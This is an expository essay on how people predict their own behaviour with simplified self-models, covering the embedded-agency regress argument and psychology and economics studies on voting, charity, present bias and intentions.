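# Whether people predict themselves with simplified self-models, and what this suggests for machine agents

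## The problem of predicting oneself with a limited mind

Self-prediction means forecasting one's own future actions. People often do this, such as when they tell a friend "I'll be home by nine", accept a deadline, or buy a year's gym membership. A few people record their predictions with probabilities. One entry in *calibration of a thousand predictions*, a personal forecasting record, gives a probability of 0.97 for being home by 9pm.

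It is not obvious what a person bases the 0.97 on. The evening depends partly on trains and traffic, and partly on choices the person has yet to make, such as when to stop work and whether to stay for a drink. The brain processes that will determine those choices are far too complex for the same brain to work through in advance, so the person must get the number from something much simpler. One proposal is that people use a rough model of themselves, and that a machine could do the same.

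Such an image is a kind of self-model. In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), an early paper on artificial intelligence, Marvin Minsky defined one object as a model of another, for a given user, to the extent that the user can answer questions about the second by consulting the first. A self-model is then any stored or computed representation that a system uses to answer questions about itself. Examples include the sentence "I am usually punctual" and a complete copy of a program's own code. On this definition, how good a self-model is depends on the question. "I am usually punctual" helps predict when a person will arrive at dinner, but not what they will order.

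### Why an exact self-model starts an endless loop

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain why an agent can't have a perfect self-model by comparing two characters. Alexei, who is playing a video game, can hold the whole game in mind, and because he is outside it, he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, so a complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of Emmy. That model would have to be as big as Emmy herself, so it couldn't fit inside her head.

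Storing a self-description is easier than running it to predict oneself. Minsky pointed out in 1965 that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealization of a computer, can print a full description of itself and still carry out any other computation. It can even use the description to work out what it would do in some hypothetical situation. But no machine can analyze exactly what it is doing at every step while it does it, because it would never get past the first step. Demski and Garrabrant describe a version of the problem with two agents. If each predicts the other by running the other's computation, neither ever finishes. A single agent that tries to predict its present decision by running itself has the same problem.

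A small equation shows the loop. Let *C* be the total cost of a decision, counted in computing steps, and let *c* be the cost of everything in it apart from the self-prediction. Suppose the decision requires the agent to run an exact copy of itself making that same decision. Because the copy is exact, it also costs *C*:

*C* = *c* + *C*

Subtracting *C* from both sides leaves *c* = 0, which is false for any decision that takes work, so no finite *C* satisfies the equation. The total is the endless sum *c* + *c* + *c* + ..., which is the regress.

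Now let the agent consult a cheap model instead, at a cost of *s* each time, and let it do so *n* times:

*C* = *c* + *ns*

If the rest of the decision takes 1,000 steps and the agent calls the simplified model five times at 20 steps each, the total is 1,100 steps. This works only if the simplified model never calls the full agent, which would put *C* back on the right-hand side of the equation. The simplified model also must not contain a model of itself, or a smaller loop starts inside it. A model that meets this second condition is a non-self-referential self-model. Minsky's 1965 paper already includes the idea that a machine's internal model of itself can be much simplified, and that the model inside that one can be empty.

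Another solution is to cut the loop off after a few levels, but this takes a lot of computation. If every copy makes three calls to further copies, running the original and five levels below it takes 364 times *c*. The copies at the bottom still need an answer without calling further copies, so they have to use a quick guess.

### The "Approximate Self"

Demski and Garrabrant published their argument in 2018 as a series of web posts, including *Embedded World-Models*. In a comment on that post, a reader asked why an agent could not predict using a low-resolution simulation of its own behavior, called "Approximate Self". The reader suspected that people already do this. To foresee a conversation, the reader would imagine saying what a "reasonable person" might say. Perhaps a machine could use a similar approximation that made no reference to itself.

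The comment does not distinguish a low-resolution simulation of one's own behavior from a model of a "reasonable person." Either would stop the regress, and both are heuristic self-models, which replace the real causes of one's conduct with a few easy cues such as traits, intentions or what a typical person does. But only the simulation would contain information about the particular agent, for instance that this speaker tends to interrupt, because the "reasonable person" is a generic figure that anyone could use to predict anyone's behavior.

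The brief reply to the comment was that, to do this, the agent must reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which requires an account of logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, as when a person knows all the rules of arithmetic but not yet the product of two long numbers. Standard probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty because it treats a reasoner as already knowing every consequence of its beliefs.

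This is a gap in the proposal more than a refutation of it. The Approximate Self returns an answer such as "I would probably decline", and the agent must decide how far to trust it before the computation that will settle the matter has run. There is no generally accepted theory of how to do this. In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the longer text of the same post, Demski and Garrabrant themselves observe that people are used to living with shorthands, and that mathematicians seem to guess at unproved statements without special difficulty. So the lack of a theory doesn't stop anyone from using a rough self-model, but it does mean that nobody can work out from first principles how reliable one will be.

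Another comment under *Embedded World-Models* cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and concludes that an agent whose model leaves out part of the world will act less than optimally. In self-prediction, the missing detail matters only if it would have changed the answer. Demski and Garrabrant remark in another context that a driver plans the route through a new city and works out the individual steps later. A further comment objects to the word "approximation". A strong chess player may choose the same moves as a weighted poll of all chess players would, without conducting such a poll even roughly. Similarly, "I am punctual" can give the right answer without being a rough copy of anything in the brain, and its accuracy has to be tested.

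Minsky had made a broader claim some years before in *The Emotion Machine* (2006). In a section called *Self-Models and Self-Consistency*, he asked how a brain with trillions of connections could ever become predictable to itself, and answered that people learn to represent things in extremely simple ways. "Joan is tidy," for example, summarizes much of her behavior. People use such traits to predict which plans they would carry out and drop the others, since a plan is worthless to someone who will abandon it halfway. Minsky (2005), in *The Self*, a draft of a later chapter, added that one such model is never enough. Joan sees herself as sociable among friends and anxious among strangers, and a single model covering every setting would become too complex to use.

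Minsky based all this on everyday examples and the needs of a planning system, without experiments. People readily accept vague, horoscope-style descriptions of their character, and he suggested in his draft that this may be because they hold so many self-models that almost any statement matches one. If so, a person's feeling that a trait fits them is weak evidence that it predicts their behavior.

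### Size and feedback

The regress is a problem of size, because the working model has to be smaller than the agent and so leaves things out. A separate problem would affect even a predictor of unlimited size. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a mapmaker who wants to draw the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong. More detail does not help the mapmaker, because the builders will depart from whatever route the map shows.

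Making or learning a prediction can change the action predicted, an effect called feedback. Someone who resolves to do the opposite of whatever forecast they hear will falsify every yes-or-no forecast, while someone who goes along with forecasts will confirm whichever they hear, "you will go" or "you will stay". A prediction that remains correct after the agent has reacted to it is a fixed point. The contrary person has none, and the compliant person has two, so a predictor could steer the compliant person by choosing which one to announce. Forecasts stated as probabilities sometimes have a fixed point where yes-or-no forecasts have none. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players who can foresee each other reach a stable state only when both choose each move a third of the time.

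Minsky's account of traits depends on self-confirming predictions. When a trait-based prediction succeeds, he wrote, people are gratified and train themselves to fit the description, so that "our imagined traits proceed to make themselves more real". Likewise, a person who says "I'll be home by nine" may leave the party early because they said so. The prediction was right, but that shows little about how much the person knew when making it. A simplified self-model can fit inside a limited mind, but its predictions can still influence the behavior they describe.

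### Two ways of being accurate

A set of self-predictions can be good in one respect and poor in another. Suppose ten people each state the chance that they will exercise tomorrow. Five say 90% and five say 70%, so the average prediction is 80%. The next day, three people from the 90% group and one from the 70% group exercise, so the actual rate is 40%. The level error is the gap between the average prediction and the actual rate, here 40 percentage points.

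The forecasts still contain information, because people who gave the higher figure were more likely to exercise. Ranking accuracy is how well predictions separate more likely cases from less likely ones. It is usually expressed as a correlation *r*, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the example, *r* is about 0.41. Subtracting 40 points from every forecast would have eliminated the level error without changing *r*. The level error would also have been zero if all ten people had said 40%, but then the forecasts would not have distinguished between them. Forecasters make a similar distinction between calibration and resolution. *One's Future Behavior as a Domain of Calibration* applies these terms to weekly forecasts of one's own planned tasks.

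Voting studies show why level error and ranking accuracy must both be measured. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013), a review of work by Dunning's psychology laboratory and others, reports a study in which 90% of eligible students said that they would vote in a coming US presidential election. Other students, who had read a little about each person's interest in the election, predicted a rate of 67%, and 61% voted. The level error was 29 points for the self-predictions and 6 for the peers' predictions. But in one of the laboratory's voting studies, ranking accuracy was almost equal, with *r* = .51 for people predicting themselves and .48 for peers who had five facts about them. This suggests little privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. However, the peers relied indirectly on self-knowledge, because facts about a person's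 interest in an election have to come from that person.

### What a self-prediction could draw on

At least four sources could supply the number in a self-prediction, and each would tend to leave its own pattern of errors.

A trait summary is a stored generalization, such as "I am punctual", that a person can use without recalling any particular event. Someone relying on it would make much the same forecast for an ordinary Tuesday as for a day with a rail strike. Their forecasts could be about right on average if the summary came from an accurate record, but too high if it were flattering. The forecasts would also lag behind changes in behavior, so a person who became unpunctual last month would still predict punctuality.

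If people predict their behavior from their current intentions, their forecasts depend on how much they now want or plan to act. They should greatly overestimate how often they will do worthy and planned things, because they give too little weight to obstacles. Their forecasts should still be moderately accurate at ranking who is more likely to act, because people who intend to vote do vote more often than people who don't. Dunning reports a sign of this in students predicting exam results. They gave too much weight to the score they were aiming for when predicting their own results, but relied, more sensibly, on past achievement when predicting other students' results.

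Predicting oneself from knowledge of people in general would produce nearly the reverse pattern. Such knowledge can capture how a situation affects most people but fail to distinguish between people in the same situation. A generic control can test for this by asking the same question about other people or a typical agent. If people rely on general knowledge, their answers for themselves and others should agree. In the voting study the answers differed by 23 points, which is evidence against the idea that people predict for themselves what they would predict for a typical person. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they predict what the "reasonable person" of the original comment would do, since that person may be more dutiful than the typical one. Still, *Self-monitoring and self-protective biases in use of consensus information* reports two studies in which people were willing to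 use information about what others do when predicting their own behavior.

Lastly, a person might use self-simulation, running their own decision process on imagined circumstances. This could work in situations they have never faced, where they have no record to summarize, and it would reproduce their quirks of judgment. It is likely to go wrong when the imagined scene differs from the real one, for example when someone who has just eaten imagines shopping while hungry. It does not restart the regress as long as the imagined decision does not require another self-prediction.

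These patterns overlap, so one result may fit several of them. In another study that Dunning describes, students considered whether they would help a research assistant pick up spilled puzzle pieces. They put their own chance of helping at roughly 90%, whether alone or in a group of three. They put other students' chance at 72% alone and 50% in the group. The actual rates were 50% and 23%. The students overestimated how often others would help but came close on the effect of the group, which they missed entirely when predicting themselves. A fixed trait ("I am helpful"), a good intention, or a simulation that left out the awkwardness of the group would each produce the flat 90%.

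People's accounts of how they predict their own behavior are useful but limited evidence. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, sorted such accounts into five categories of information, and found that considering one's dispositions and how often one had done something in the past helped accuracy. But a person's account of how they reached a forecast also comes from a self-model, and may be wrong. Stronger evidence comes from changing one factor, such as the strength of an intention, while holding the others fixed, and checking whether the forecast changes and whether the behavior changes with it.

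## Studies that compare people's predictions with what they later did

In the most direct tests of self-prediction, researchers ask people whether they will vote, give to charity or finish a piece of work, and then record what those people, or others like them, do. Most of these studies include a generic control, in which participants predict the behavior of either the average member of their group or a particular person they know a few facts about.

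People typically believe that they are more likely than their peers to act generously, and they can't all be right. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. Answering this requires comparing people's predictions about themselves and about their peers with actual behavior, not just with each other.

Studies that compare one group's predictions with the behavior of a separate but similar group can measure the level error but not ranking accuracy, because they cannot match each prediction with an action. Studies that follow the same people can measure both, but making a prediction may change what people do. In *The Self-Prophecy Effect*, Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988) tried to use this effect to raise voter turnout. They telephoned registered voters in Seattle less than 48 hours before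 an election and asked them to predict whether they would vote. If the question does raise turnout, it brings behavior closer to the flattering prediction, so a study that follows the same people will understate how wrong their predictions would otherwise have been.

### Charity, voting and cooperation

In one of Epley and Dunning's studies, students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming drive for the American Cancer Society. Five weeks later, according to the journalist Benedict Carey, the researchers checked how many of them had bought one. Another study used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. The table compares these results with those of the voting study, using figures from Dunning.

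| Behavior | Predicted for self | Predicted for others | Actual rate | Level error, self | Level error, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% | 40 points | 13 points |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% | 29 points | 6 points |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% | 23 points | 3 points |

The level error is three to eight times as large for the self as for others. People thought too highly of themselves, while their low opinion of their peers was roughly right.

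When predictions are a plain yes or no, a gap this large between the predicted and actual rates also limits how accurately the predictions can rank people. Even if every student who bought a daffodil had predicted it, only 43 of every 83 students who said yes would have bought one, and the correlation between prediction and purchase could not have exceeded about .39.

A donation experiment gave a similar result on a much smaller scale. Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001) describes students who predicted that they would give away about half of a $5 participation fee and that others would give about $1.80. Students who got the chance gave $1.53 on average. Donations totaled $19.89, which is thirteen gifts of that size. Had the students kept to their predictions, charities would have received $31.72, or $2.44 per student. An average over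 thirteen people could easily have come out fifty cents higher or lower, so the 27-cent error in the predictions about others is indistinguishable from zero. The 91-cent error in the self-predictions is convincing mainly because larger groups made the same mistake.

### Allowing for the situation

A correct average prediction is limited evidence that someone understands other people, because a cynic who always guesses low will often be close to the true rate of generous acts. A forecast that changes with circumstances, by about as much as the behavior does, is better evidence.

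*Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) summarizes three studies in which Emily Balcetis and Dunning looked for this. One was the experiment with spilled puzzle pieces, where students expected a group of bystanders to reduce other people's helping but not their own. In another, students watched funny or boring videos that put them in a good or bad mood, and were then invited to donate part of their fee. Those in a bad mood gave 23% less. In the last, students marked their own quizzes, and they cheated more when they were anonymous. Students predicting for their peers expected both effects, though they underestimated how large they were. Predicting for themselves, they expected to give the same amount in either mood and to be just as honest with or without anonymity. Cynicism about their peers would not have told them that boring videos reduce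 donations, so the students did know something about how situations affect people, but they didn't apply it to themselves.

In an experiment described in the Cornell release, students could do an onerous task themselves or assign it to someone else, either another student or a ten-year-old girl likely to struggle with it. Many predicted that they would do it themselves, particularly to spare the girl. Most of those who faced the real choice took the easier job, and they did so just as often when the girl would get the hard one. When predicting their behavior, these students gave weight to a circumstance that had no effect on it, whereas people in the puzzle study ignored one that had a large effect.

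The two results fit together if people predict what they would have good reason to do. A child's weakness is a reason to spare her, but the presence of two other people is no reason to leave puzzle pieces on the floor. In a related finding that Dunning mentions, students predicting who would give to charity attributed giving to character and attitudes, while students who had just faced the choice themselves attributed it to the situation.

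This overestimation is not universal. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, compared people from cultures that stress individual autonomy with people from cultures that stress social ties. In one study, as Dunning describes it, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many candies they would give to other children, and a week later the researchers asked them to give. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave on average as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' giving accurately. The collectivist children's predictions may have matched their giving because they predicted modestly, or because they treated their predictions as promises and gave enough to keep them.

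### Separating likely from less likely cases

In Dunning's exam study with Helzer, and in a similar study with a laboratory task, participants predicted their own scores. A peer who saw each participant's past achievement and target score also predicted that participant's score. The two sets of predictions correlated equally well with the results, so self-predictions were no better than peer predictions at showing who would score higher. Self-predictions were also more optimistic, because people gave more weight to their own targets than their peers did.

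A made-up example shows how the rankings can match while the levels differ. Suppose every student aims for ten marks above their past average and then scores at that average. Students who give the aim 70% of the weight when predicting their own scores will predict seven marks too many, while peers who give it 20% will predict two marks too many. Both sets of predictions rank the class in the same order. In the real studies, people thought past results were the better guide to someone else's score, but the same people said that anyone predicting *their* score would do better to look at what they were aiming for.

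Dunning cites studies in which roommates and parents predicted more accurately than students how long the students' romances would last, and in which peer ratings were better than self-ratings at identifying naval officers who would win early promotion. But these outcomes depend heavily on what other people decide, so the studies don't isolate how well people can predict their own actions.

Voting is closer to a person's own act, and public records show who voted. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched 29,403 interviews from three American elections with those records. The next table counts people as predicting that they would vote only if they chose the firmest answer available ("almost certain", "yes" or "definitely"). The level errors and correlations are calculated from Rogers and Aida's published counts.

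| Election | Gave the firmest answer | Voted | Level error | Ranking accuracy (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 points | .16 |
| 2009 New Jersey | 66.3% | 41.5% | 25 points | .12 |
| 2011 Wisconsin recall | 78.8% | 75.1% | 4 points | .34 |

In the 2008 surveys, predicted turnout matched actual turnout exactly, but the individual predictions were poor and their errors happened to cancel. About 13% of people who were almost certain to vote did not, and about 55% of the few who said they would not vote did. The match also depends on how the answers are read, since counting "probably" as a prediction to vote would widen the gap between predicted and actual turnout to nine points. New Jersey has the largest error partly because the organizers surveyed Black and Hispanic citizens who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006, and occasional voters find it hard to predict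 whether they will vote, as does anyone else.

The people who said they would not vote and then did are hard to explain if self-predictions are simply flattering. Rogers and Aida considered several explanations. If respondents had said "no" just to end the call, they should have turned out more often than those who answered "50-50", but they turned out less often. Perhaps the people who voted after saying they would not had failed to foresee the excitement of election day and the influence of friends who were voting. Consistent with this, the error was most common in the presidential election, the most prominent of the three. However, if people were gradually picking up on the mood, their predictions should have become more accurate over the five months before the 2008 vote, and they did not. Some respondents may also have said "no" to express disgust with politics rather than to make a sincere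 prediction.

The "yes" answers may not all have been sincere either. MindBlog's *predicting whether you are going to vote* (2016) presents two studies, with 4,463 and 3,064 people, in which campaign callers rated how likely each person was to vote. Most of those who said they would vote did not. In the first study, people whom the callers rated 100% likely to vote were twice as likely to do so as those rated unlikely, and the second study replicated the result. The callers therefore learned something from a short phone call beyond the answer itself. The speakers may have privately doubted their answer, or the callers may have noticed a hesitation that the speakers had not. If the speakers had doubts, part of the measured error lies in what people say rather than in what they believe about themselves.

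### The use of one's own record

People differ from one another in lasting ways, so predicting the average person's behavior for everyone misses who is more likely to act in a given way. The holier-than-thou studies can still give the impression that people would do best to ignore what they know about themselves and predict what the average person does, and Dunning's own advice leans that way.

Osberg and Shrauger found that information about an individual was useful for prediction when it concerned the person's dispositions or personal base rate (how often they had done the thing before). Both correlational and experimental tests supported this.

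The voting records confirm the value of the base rate, since an outsider with the official record could predict whether citizens would vote better than the citizens themselves did. Rogers and Aida built statistical models that predicted turnout from age and gender, plus self-predictions, past votes, or both. In the 2008 data, the model with self-predictions explained 4.0% of the variation in turnout, the model with past votes 10.8%, and the model with both 12.3%. In Wisconsin the figures were 13.6%, 18.1% and 22.1%. Adding self-predictions to past votes improved the models a little, so self-predictions contained some information about the coming election that past votes did not. A person might know, for instance, that they will be traveling that day.

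In an experiment within the Wisconsin survey, recalling whether they had voted in a past election did not help people predict whether they would vote in the next one. Callers asked some respondents, chosen at random, whether they had voted in a similar election that April before asking about the coming one, and asked the others in the reverse order. About 80% of respondents remembered April correctly. Of those asked about April first, 80.4% predicted correctly, compared with 80.3% of the others. Rogers and Aida could not tell whether people already take their record into account without prompting or remember it and disregard it.

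This does not necessarily conflict with Osberg and Shrauger, because the two studies asked people to do different things. People can recall one vote without working out how often they vote, and they can recall a fact without basing a forecast on it.

People can also mispredict their behavior because they misremember it. Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2023), in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, found that people overestimated both their past and future attendance, and were more likely to recall attendances than absences. Those who overestimated their past attendance more also overestimated their future attendance more. Such people would repeat the error if they based their predictions on what they remembered. The link between the two overestimates is a correlation, so a flattering self-image might also be distorting both the memory and the prediction.

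### Predictions about paid work

Most of the behaviors so far are ones that people like to be seen doing, so some of the level error could come from a wish to look good. Economists have run similar tests on dull paid work, where participants have less to show off about and are bound by their choices.

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants choose how many unpleasant transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. The experiment ran over seven weeks, and participants also predicted what they would choose when the later dates arrived. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for a later date, a pattern known as present bias.

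A simple model turns this into a measure of self-knowledge. Let *w* be the pay for one more task, which always comes later, and let *c* be the effort that the task costs. A person planning work for a future date accepts the task if *w* is greater than *c*. When the work is due now, the effort is immediate but the pay is still to come, and a present-biased person discounts the pay by a factor β. They accept only if

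β*w* > *c*

Augenblick and Rabin estimated β at 0.83, so ten dollars of later pay motivated immediate work about as much as $8.30 would have without the bias. A person's *predictions* of their immediate choices reveal the factor they believe they have, written β̂. Someone who knows their own bias fully has β̂ = β, and someone unaware of it has β̂ = 1. The share of the bias that a person understands is

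(1 − β̂) / (1 − β)

If β is 0.83 and β̂ is 0.98, for example, the share of their present bias that people anticipate is 0.02/0.17, or about 12%. An earlier version of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* reported a share of 9–18% from individual estimates. Group-level estimates of β̂ were 1.00 to 1.01, which means no awareness of the bias. So people can make self-predictions that are too high without wishing to seem generous.

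Paying people for accurate predictions is harder in these studies than in most forecasting studies because participants can make their own predictions come true. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, points out that participants may change their later choices to collect the bonus, and that those who foresee this may deliberately predict a lot of work to force themselves to do it. Fedyk kept the bonus between 10 and 40 cents and paid it to only half of the participants, and the results were the same with and without payment. In an earlier study, Augenblick and Rabin reminded participants of their predictions before the final choice. The reminder should have drawn choices toward the predictions, so the error they still found is stronger evidence that people mispredict their own behavior.

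Fedyk's main contribution was to add the generic control that the earlier experiment lacked, by also asking people to predict what others would do. In a preliminary survey, 57 accounting students at the University of San Francisco predicted when they or their classmates would email the instructor their choice of company for a project. No two students could have the same company, so they had a reason to email early. On average, they predicted 22 days before the deadline for themselves and 9 for their classmates. The actual average was 7, so the predictions were too early by 15 days for themselves and 2 days for their classmates. Of the students who made both predictions, 58% expected to be earlier than their classmates and only 12% expected to be later. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) had already found the same asymmetry in academic and everyday tasks,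 where people underestimated their own completion times but not those of others.

The experiment with paid work showed the same pattern. In the published version of *Asymmetric Naïveté*, participants' β was 0.82, they believed other people's was 0.87, and their beliefs about themselves implied 1.03. By the formula above, they understood about 72% of the bias in others and none of their own. Participants who showed this asymmetry more strongly also tended to be too optimistic about how their enjoyment of the task and their free time would compare with other people's.

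People predicted themselves more accurately in the newest test. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) ran a three-day online version and analyzed 80 participants. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and had predicted choosing 10% fewer. They foresaw a drop of 3.09 tasks when the actual drop was 4.17, or about three quarters of it. Model estimates imply that they understood a smaller share of their bias, roughly 57–67%, with β between 0.70 and 0.79 and β̂ between 0.80 and 0.88. Participants with a stronger bias also generally predicted a stronger one, with a rank correlation of .77, compared with .24 to .28 in Augenblick and Rabin's data.

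Several differences in design could explain the better result. Cerrone and colleagues asked for predictions one or two days ahead, while the earlier studies asked a week or more ahead, and people may well predict their behavior tomorrow much better than their behavior next month. Their participants also made predictions after completing the day's tasks, when they had just experienced the tedium. And they estimated present bias about effort separately from present bias about money, while the earlier studies had assumed the two were equal. The sample was small, and the models that separated the two biases could not rule out that participants were wholly unaware of their bias, although the simple comparison of task numbers could. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people in general are almost wholly unaware of their own present bias.

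### People who cheated less than they predicted

In all the comparisons of self and others described so far, people expected to behave better than they did. Rimma Teper and colleagues reported the opposite in *Are we more moral than we think?* Canadian participants either took a mathematics test on which they could cheat or predicted how much they would cheat on it. Those who took the test cheated less than the other group predicted they themselves would.

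Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad repeated the test in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data. The results appear in Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*. Experiment 1 included 1,839 people from the general population of Canada and used an online version of the mathematics task. Forecasters predicted much more cheating than test-takers committed, by an average of 0.69 standard deviations. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, then about 69% of the time a randomly chosen forecaster would predict more cheating than a randomly chosen test-taker committed.

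The same experiment also measured dishonesty with a "mind game", a type of game in which players choose in their heads and then report whether they won, so nobody can catch an individual lie. The forecasting error did not appear in this game, where the association between forecasting or playing and the amount of dishonesty was only .03. Experiment 2, with 1,381 Americans, used the mathematics task again, and the difference between forecasting and playing was 0.72 standard deviations. An intervention meant to reduce the error had practically no effect (0.01 standard deviations).

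The finding is therefore solid for one task but has not generalized to another. The errors differ even among cheating tasks, since students in Balcetis and Dunning's quiz wrongly thought that anonymity would not tempt them. One possible explanation is that cheating on a mathematics test feels worse than people imagine, perhaps because the real opportunity makes them nervous, while a false report in the mind game takes little effort and carries no risk. Bø and Sjåstad's experiments do not test this explanation.

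Participants in both of their experiments also predicted that others would cheat much more than they would themselves. On the mathematics task, people cheated less than they predicted for themselves, so their self-predictions were more accurate than their predictions for others. In the daffodil, voting and prisoner's dilemma studies, people behaved worse than even the predictions for others, so those predictions were more accurate than the self-predictions. People seem to expect worse conduct from others than from themselves in all these cases, and which forecast is more accurate depends partly on how people behave. The claim that people understand others better than themselves has stronger support from the studies of mood, anonymity and groups, where participants foresaw how other people's behavior would change.

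### Correct predictions from a wrong self-model

Comparing predictions with conduct shows the size and direction of an error in a particular setting, but not how people arrived at the prediction. Epley told Carey that the gap between predicted and actual behavior depends on how well people simulate the situation, and that "our simulations are guided by our intentions". This would explain most of the errors above, but so would people relying on a flattering summary of their own traits, as with the puzzle pieces.

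Accurate predictions are also hard to interpret. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a person who is wrong about their own motives but learns to predict their behavior well. The person remembers what they did but not exactly how tempting it was. They do not revise their view of their character, so they explain surprising behavior by changing their beliefs about something else.

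A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A smoker chooses how many cigarettes to smoke each day by the rule

cigarettes = temptation − β × harm

If a smoker's temptation averages 10, the future harm is 10, and the weight they give that harm (β) is 0.7, they smoke 10 − 7 = 3 cigarettes a day. But they believe their β is 0.9, so at first they predict 10 − 9 = 1. After months of smoking three a day, they conclude that temptation averages 12, rather than that they care less about the future than they thought. They now predict 12 − 9 = 3, which is right, so a researcher comparing predictions with conduct would find no error, even though the smoker still overestimates β.

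The mistake shows when circumstances change. If the harm rises to 12, the smoker predicts 12 − 10.8 = 1.2 cigarettes, but smokes 10 − 8.4 = 1.6. They overestimate how strongly they will react because they still believe they give the future more weight than they do. In the full model, the false belief about temptation can also make the person smoke more than someone who knew their own bias.

Heidhues and colleagues argue that economists have been too quick to treat correct predictions as proof of self-knowledge. They also think their model explains why people seem to become good at predicting themselves in some familiar settings but remain naive in most experiments, where the choices are new to them. The evidence is only suggestive, because no one has tested the central claim directly. They point to a study of payday loans by Allcott and colleagues, in which experienced borrowers behaved more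 as the model implies than like people who had truly learned about their bias. Borrowers in the study also mispredicted how they would respond to a change in incentives.

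## Experiments that change what people base their predictions on

If a smoker correctly predicts smoking three cigarettes a day but for the wrong reasons, the mistake shows only when the harm changes. Experimenters can make this kind of change deliberately and compare how much the prediction changes with how much the behavior changes.

Suppose a library invites its members to a talk and asks them to predict whether they will come. Among members who receive only the invitation, predicted attendance is 50% and actual attendance is 20%. Among a random half who also read a stirring description of the speaker, predicted attendance is 70% and actual attendance is 25%. The description raises predicted attendance by 20 points and actual attendance by 5, so members give its appeal four times the weight it deserves. Promising another random group a text message on the day raises actual attendance to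 40% but predicted attendance to only 52%, so these members give the message about a tenth of the weight it deserves.

Neither comparison depends on how much members overestimated their attendance overall. If they had all overestimated it by 30 points, but their forecasts had changed as much as their behavior did, they would have been too optimistic without relying too heavily on any of these cues.

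The random assignment matters because people who differ in one respect usually differ in others. Those who firmly intend to exercise may also have more free time, and that may be why they go to the gym. Webb and Sheeran (2006) raise this problem in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, since most research on intentions is correlational. They gathered 47 experimental tests of the link between intention and behavior, because researchers can learn what intentions do only by strengthening them in a randomly chosen group.

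### Answering an easier question

Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed in *Self-predictions overweight strength of current intentions* (2006) that people predict what they will do from how strongly they currently intend to do it. In *On the psychology of self-prediction* (2014), Poon, Koehler and Buehler illustrated this idea with someone whose spouse asks whether the living room will be painted before guests arrive next month.

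A careful prediction would account for drying times, a possible shortage of paint, an unfinished tax return and family visits. The person cannot easily work all that out, but they know at once how committed they feel. So instead of asking how likely they are to do it, they ask how strongly they intend to, and report the answer as a probability. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. The person may then adjust the figure for other things they recognize as relevant, such as a busy weekend, but they tend to adjust too little, so it stays close to the strength of their intention.

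Koehler and Poon use the word "translatability" for how easily an intention turns into action. A reminder or a convenient location raises it, and competing demands lower it. If they are right, people will give too much weight to intention and too little to translatability when predicting their own behavior. They will overestimate their chances of acting most when their intentions are strong and translatability is low.

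The substitution can cause errors because people don't always do what they intend. A forecast based on an unreliable cue, such as an intention, should be less extreme than the cue. Under the standard statistical rule, someone who is *z* standard deviations above average on a cue should expect to be *r* × *z* standard deviations above average on the outcome, where *r* is the correlation between the two. With *r* = .2, a person whose intention is two standard deviations stronger than average should expect to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in action. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested in 1973 that people often skip this adjustment, even when they admit that the cue is unreliable.

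Koehler and Poon first looked for the pattern in blood donation. About two weeks before a clinic opened on campus, students rated their intention to donate and estimated the probability that they would. Their estimates followed their intentions very closely. Only 20% donated, and although students with stronger intentions donated more often, the difference was smaller than their predictions implied. Because this result was correlational, the researchers also ran an experiment that varied intention and translatability separately.

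Researchers invited students to take part in an online survey two weeks later. They told some that their participation was crucial to a student's research project, and others only that it would be helpful. They also emailed some of them a reminder on the day the survey opened. The students knew in advance whether they would get one, according to The Conversation's *The road to failure is paved with good intentions*, an account by one of the researchers. Students who believed their participation was crucial reported stronger intentions and rated themselves more likely to take part, but completed the survey no more often than the others. The reminder had little effect on the predictions but a substantial effect on participation.

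Uniform optimism would not explain why the groups' forecasts differed, because it would raise everyone's forecasts alike. A stored trait summary such as "I am helpful" would not explain the difference on its own either, because random assignment should leave about as many self-described helpful people in each group.

Self-simulation could also explain these results. A student might imagine the survey opening, feel moved by a desperate researcher's request, and picture themselves clicking the link. Forgetting is harder to imagine, because anyone picturing the survey has already remembered it. The student's prediction would therefore change with the plea but not with the reminder, as Koehler and Poon's account also predicts. Some students may also have felt awkward telling a researcher in need that they probably wouldn't bother. If so, the plea changed what they said more than what they expected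 to do.

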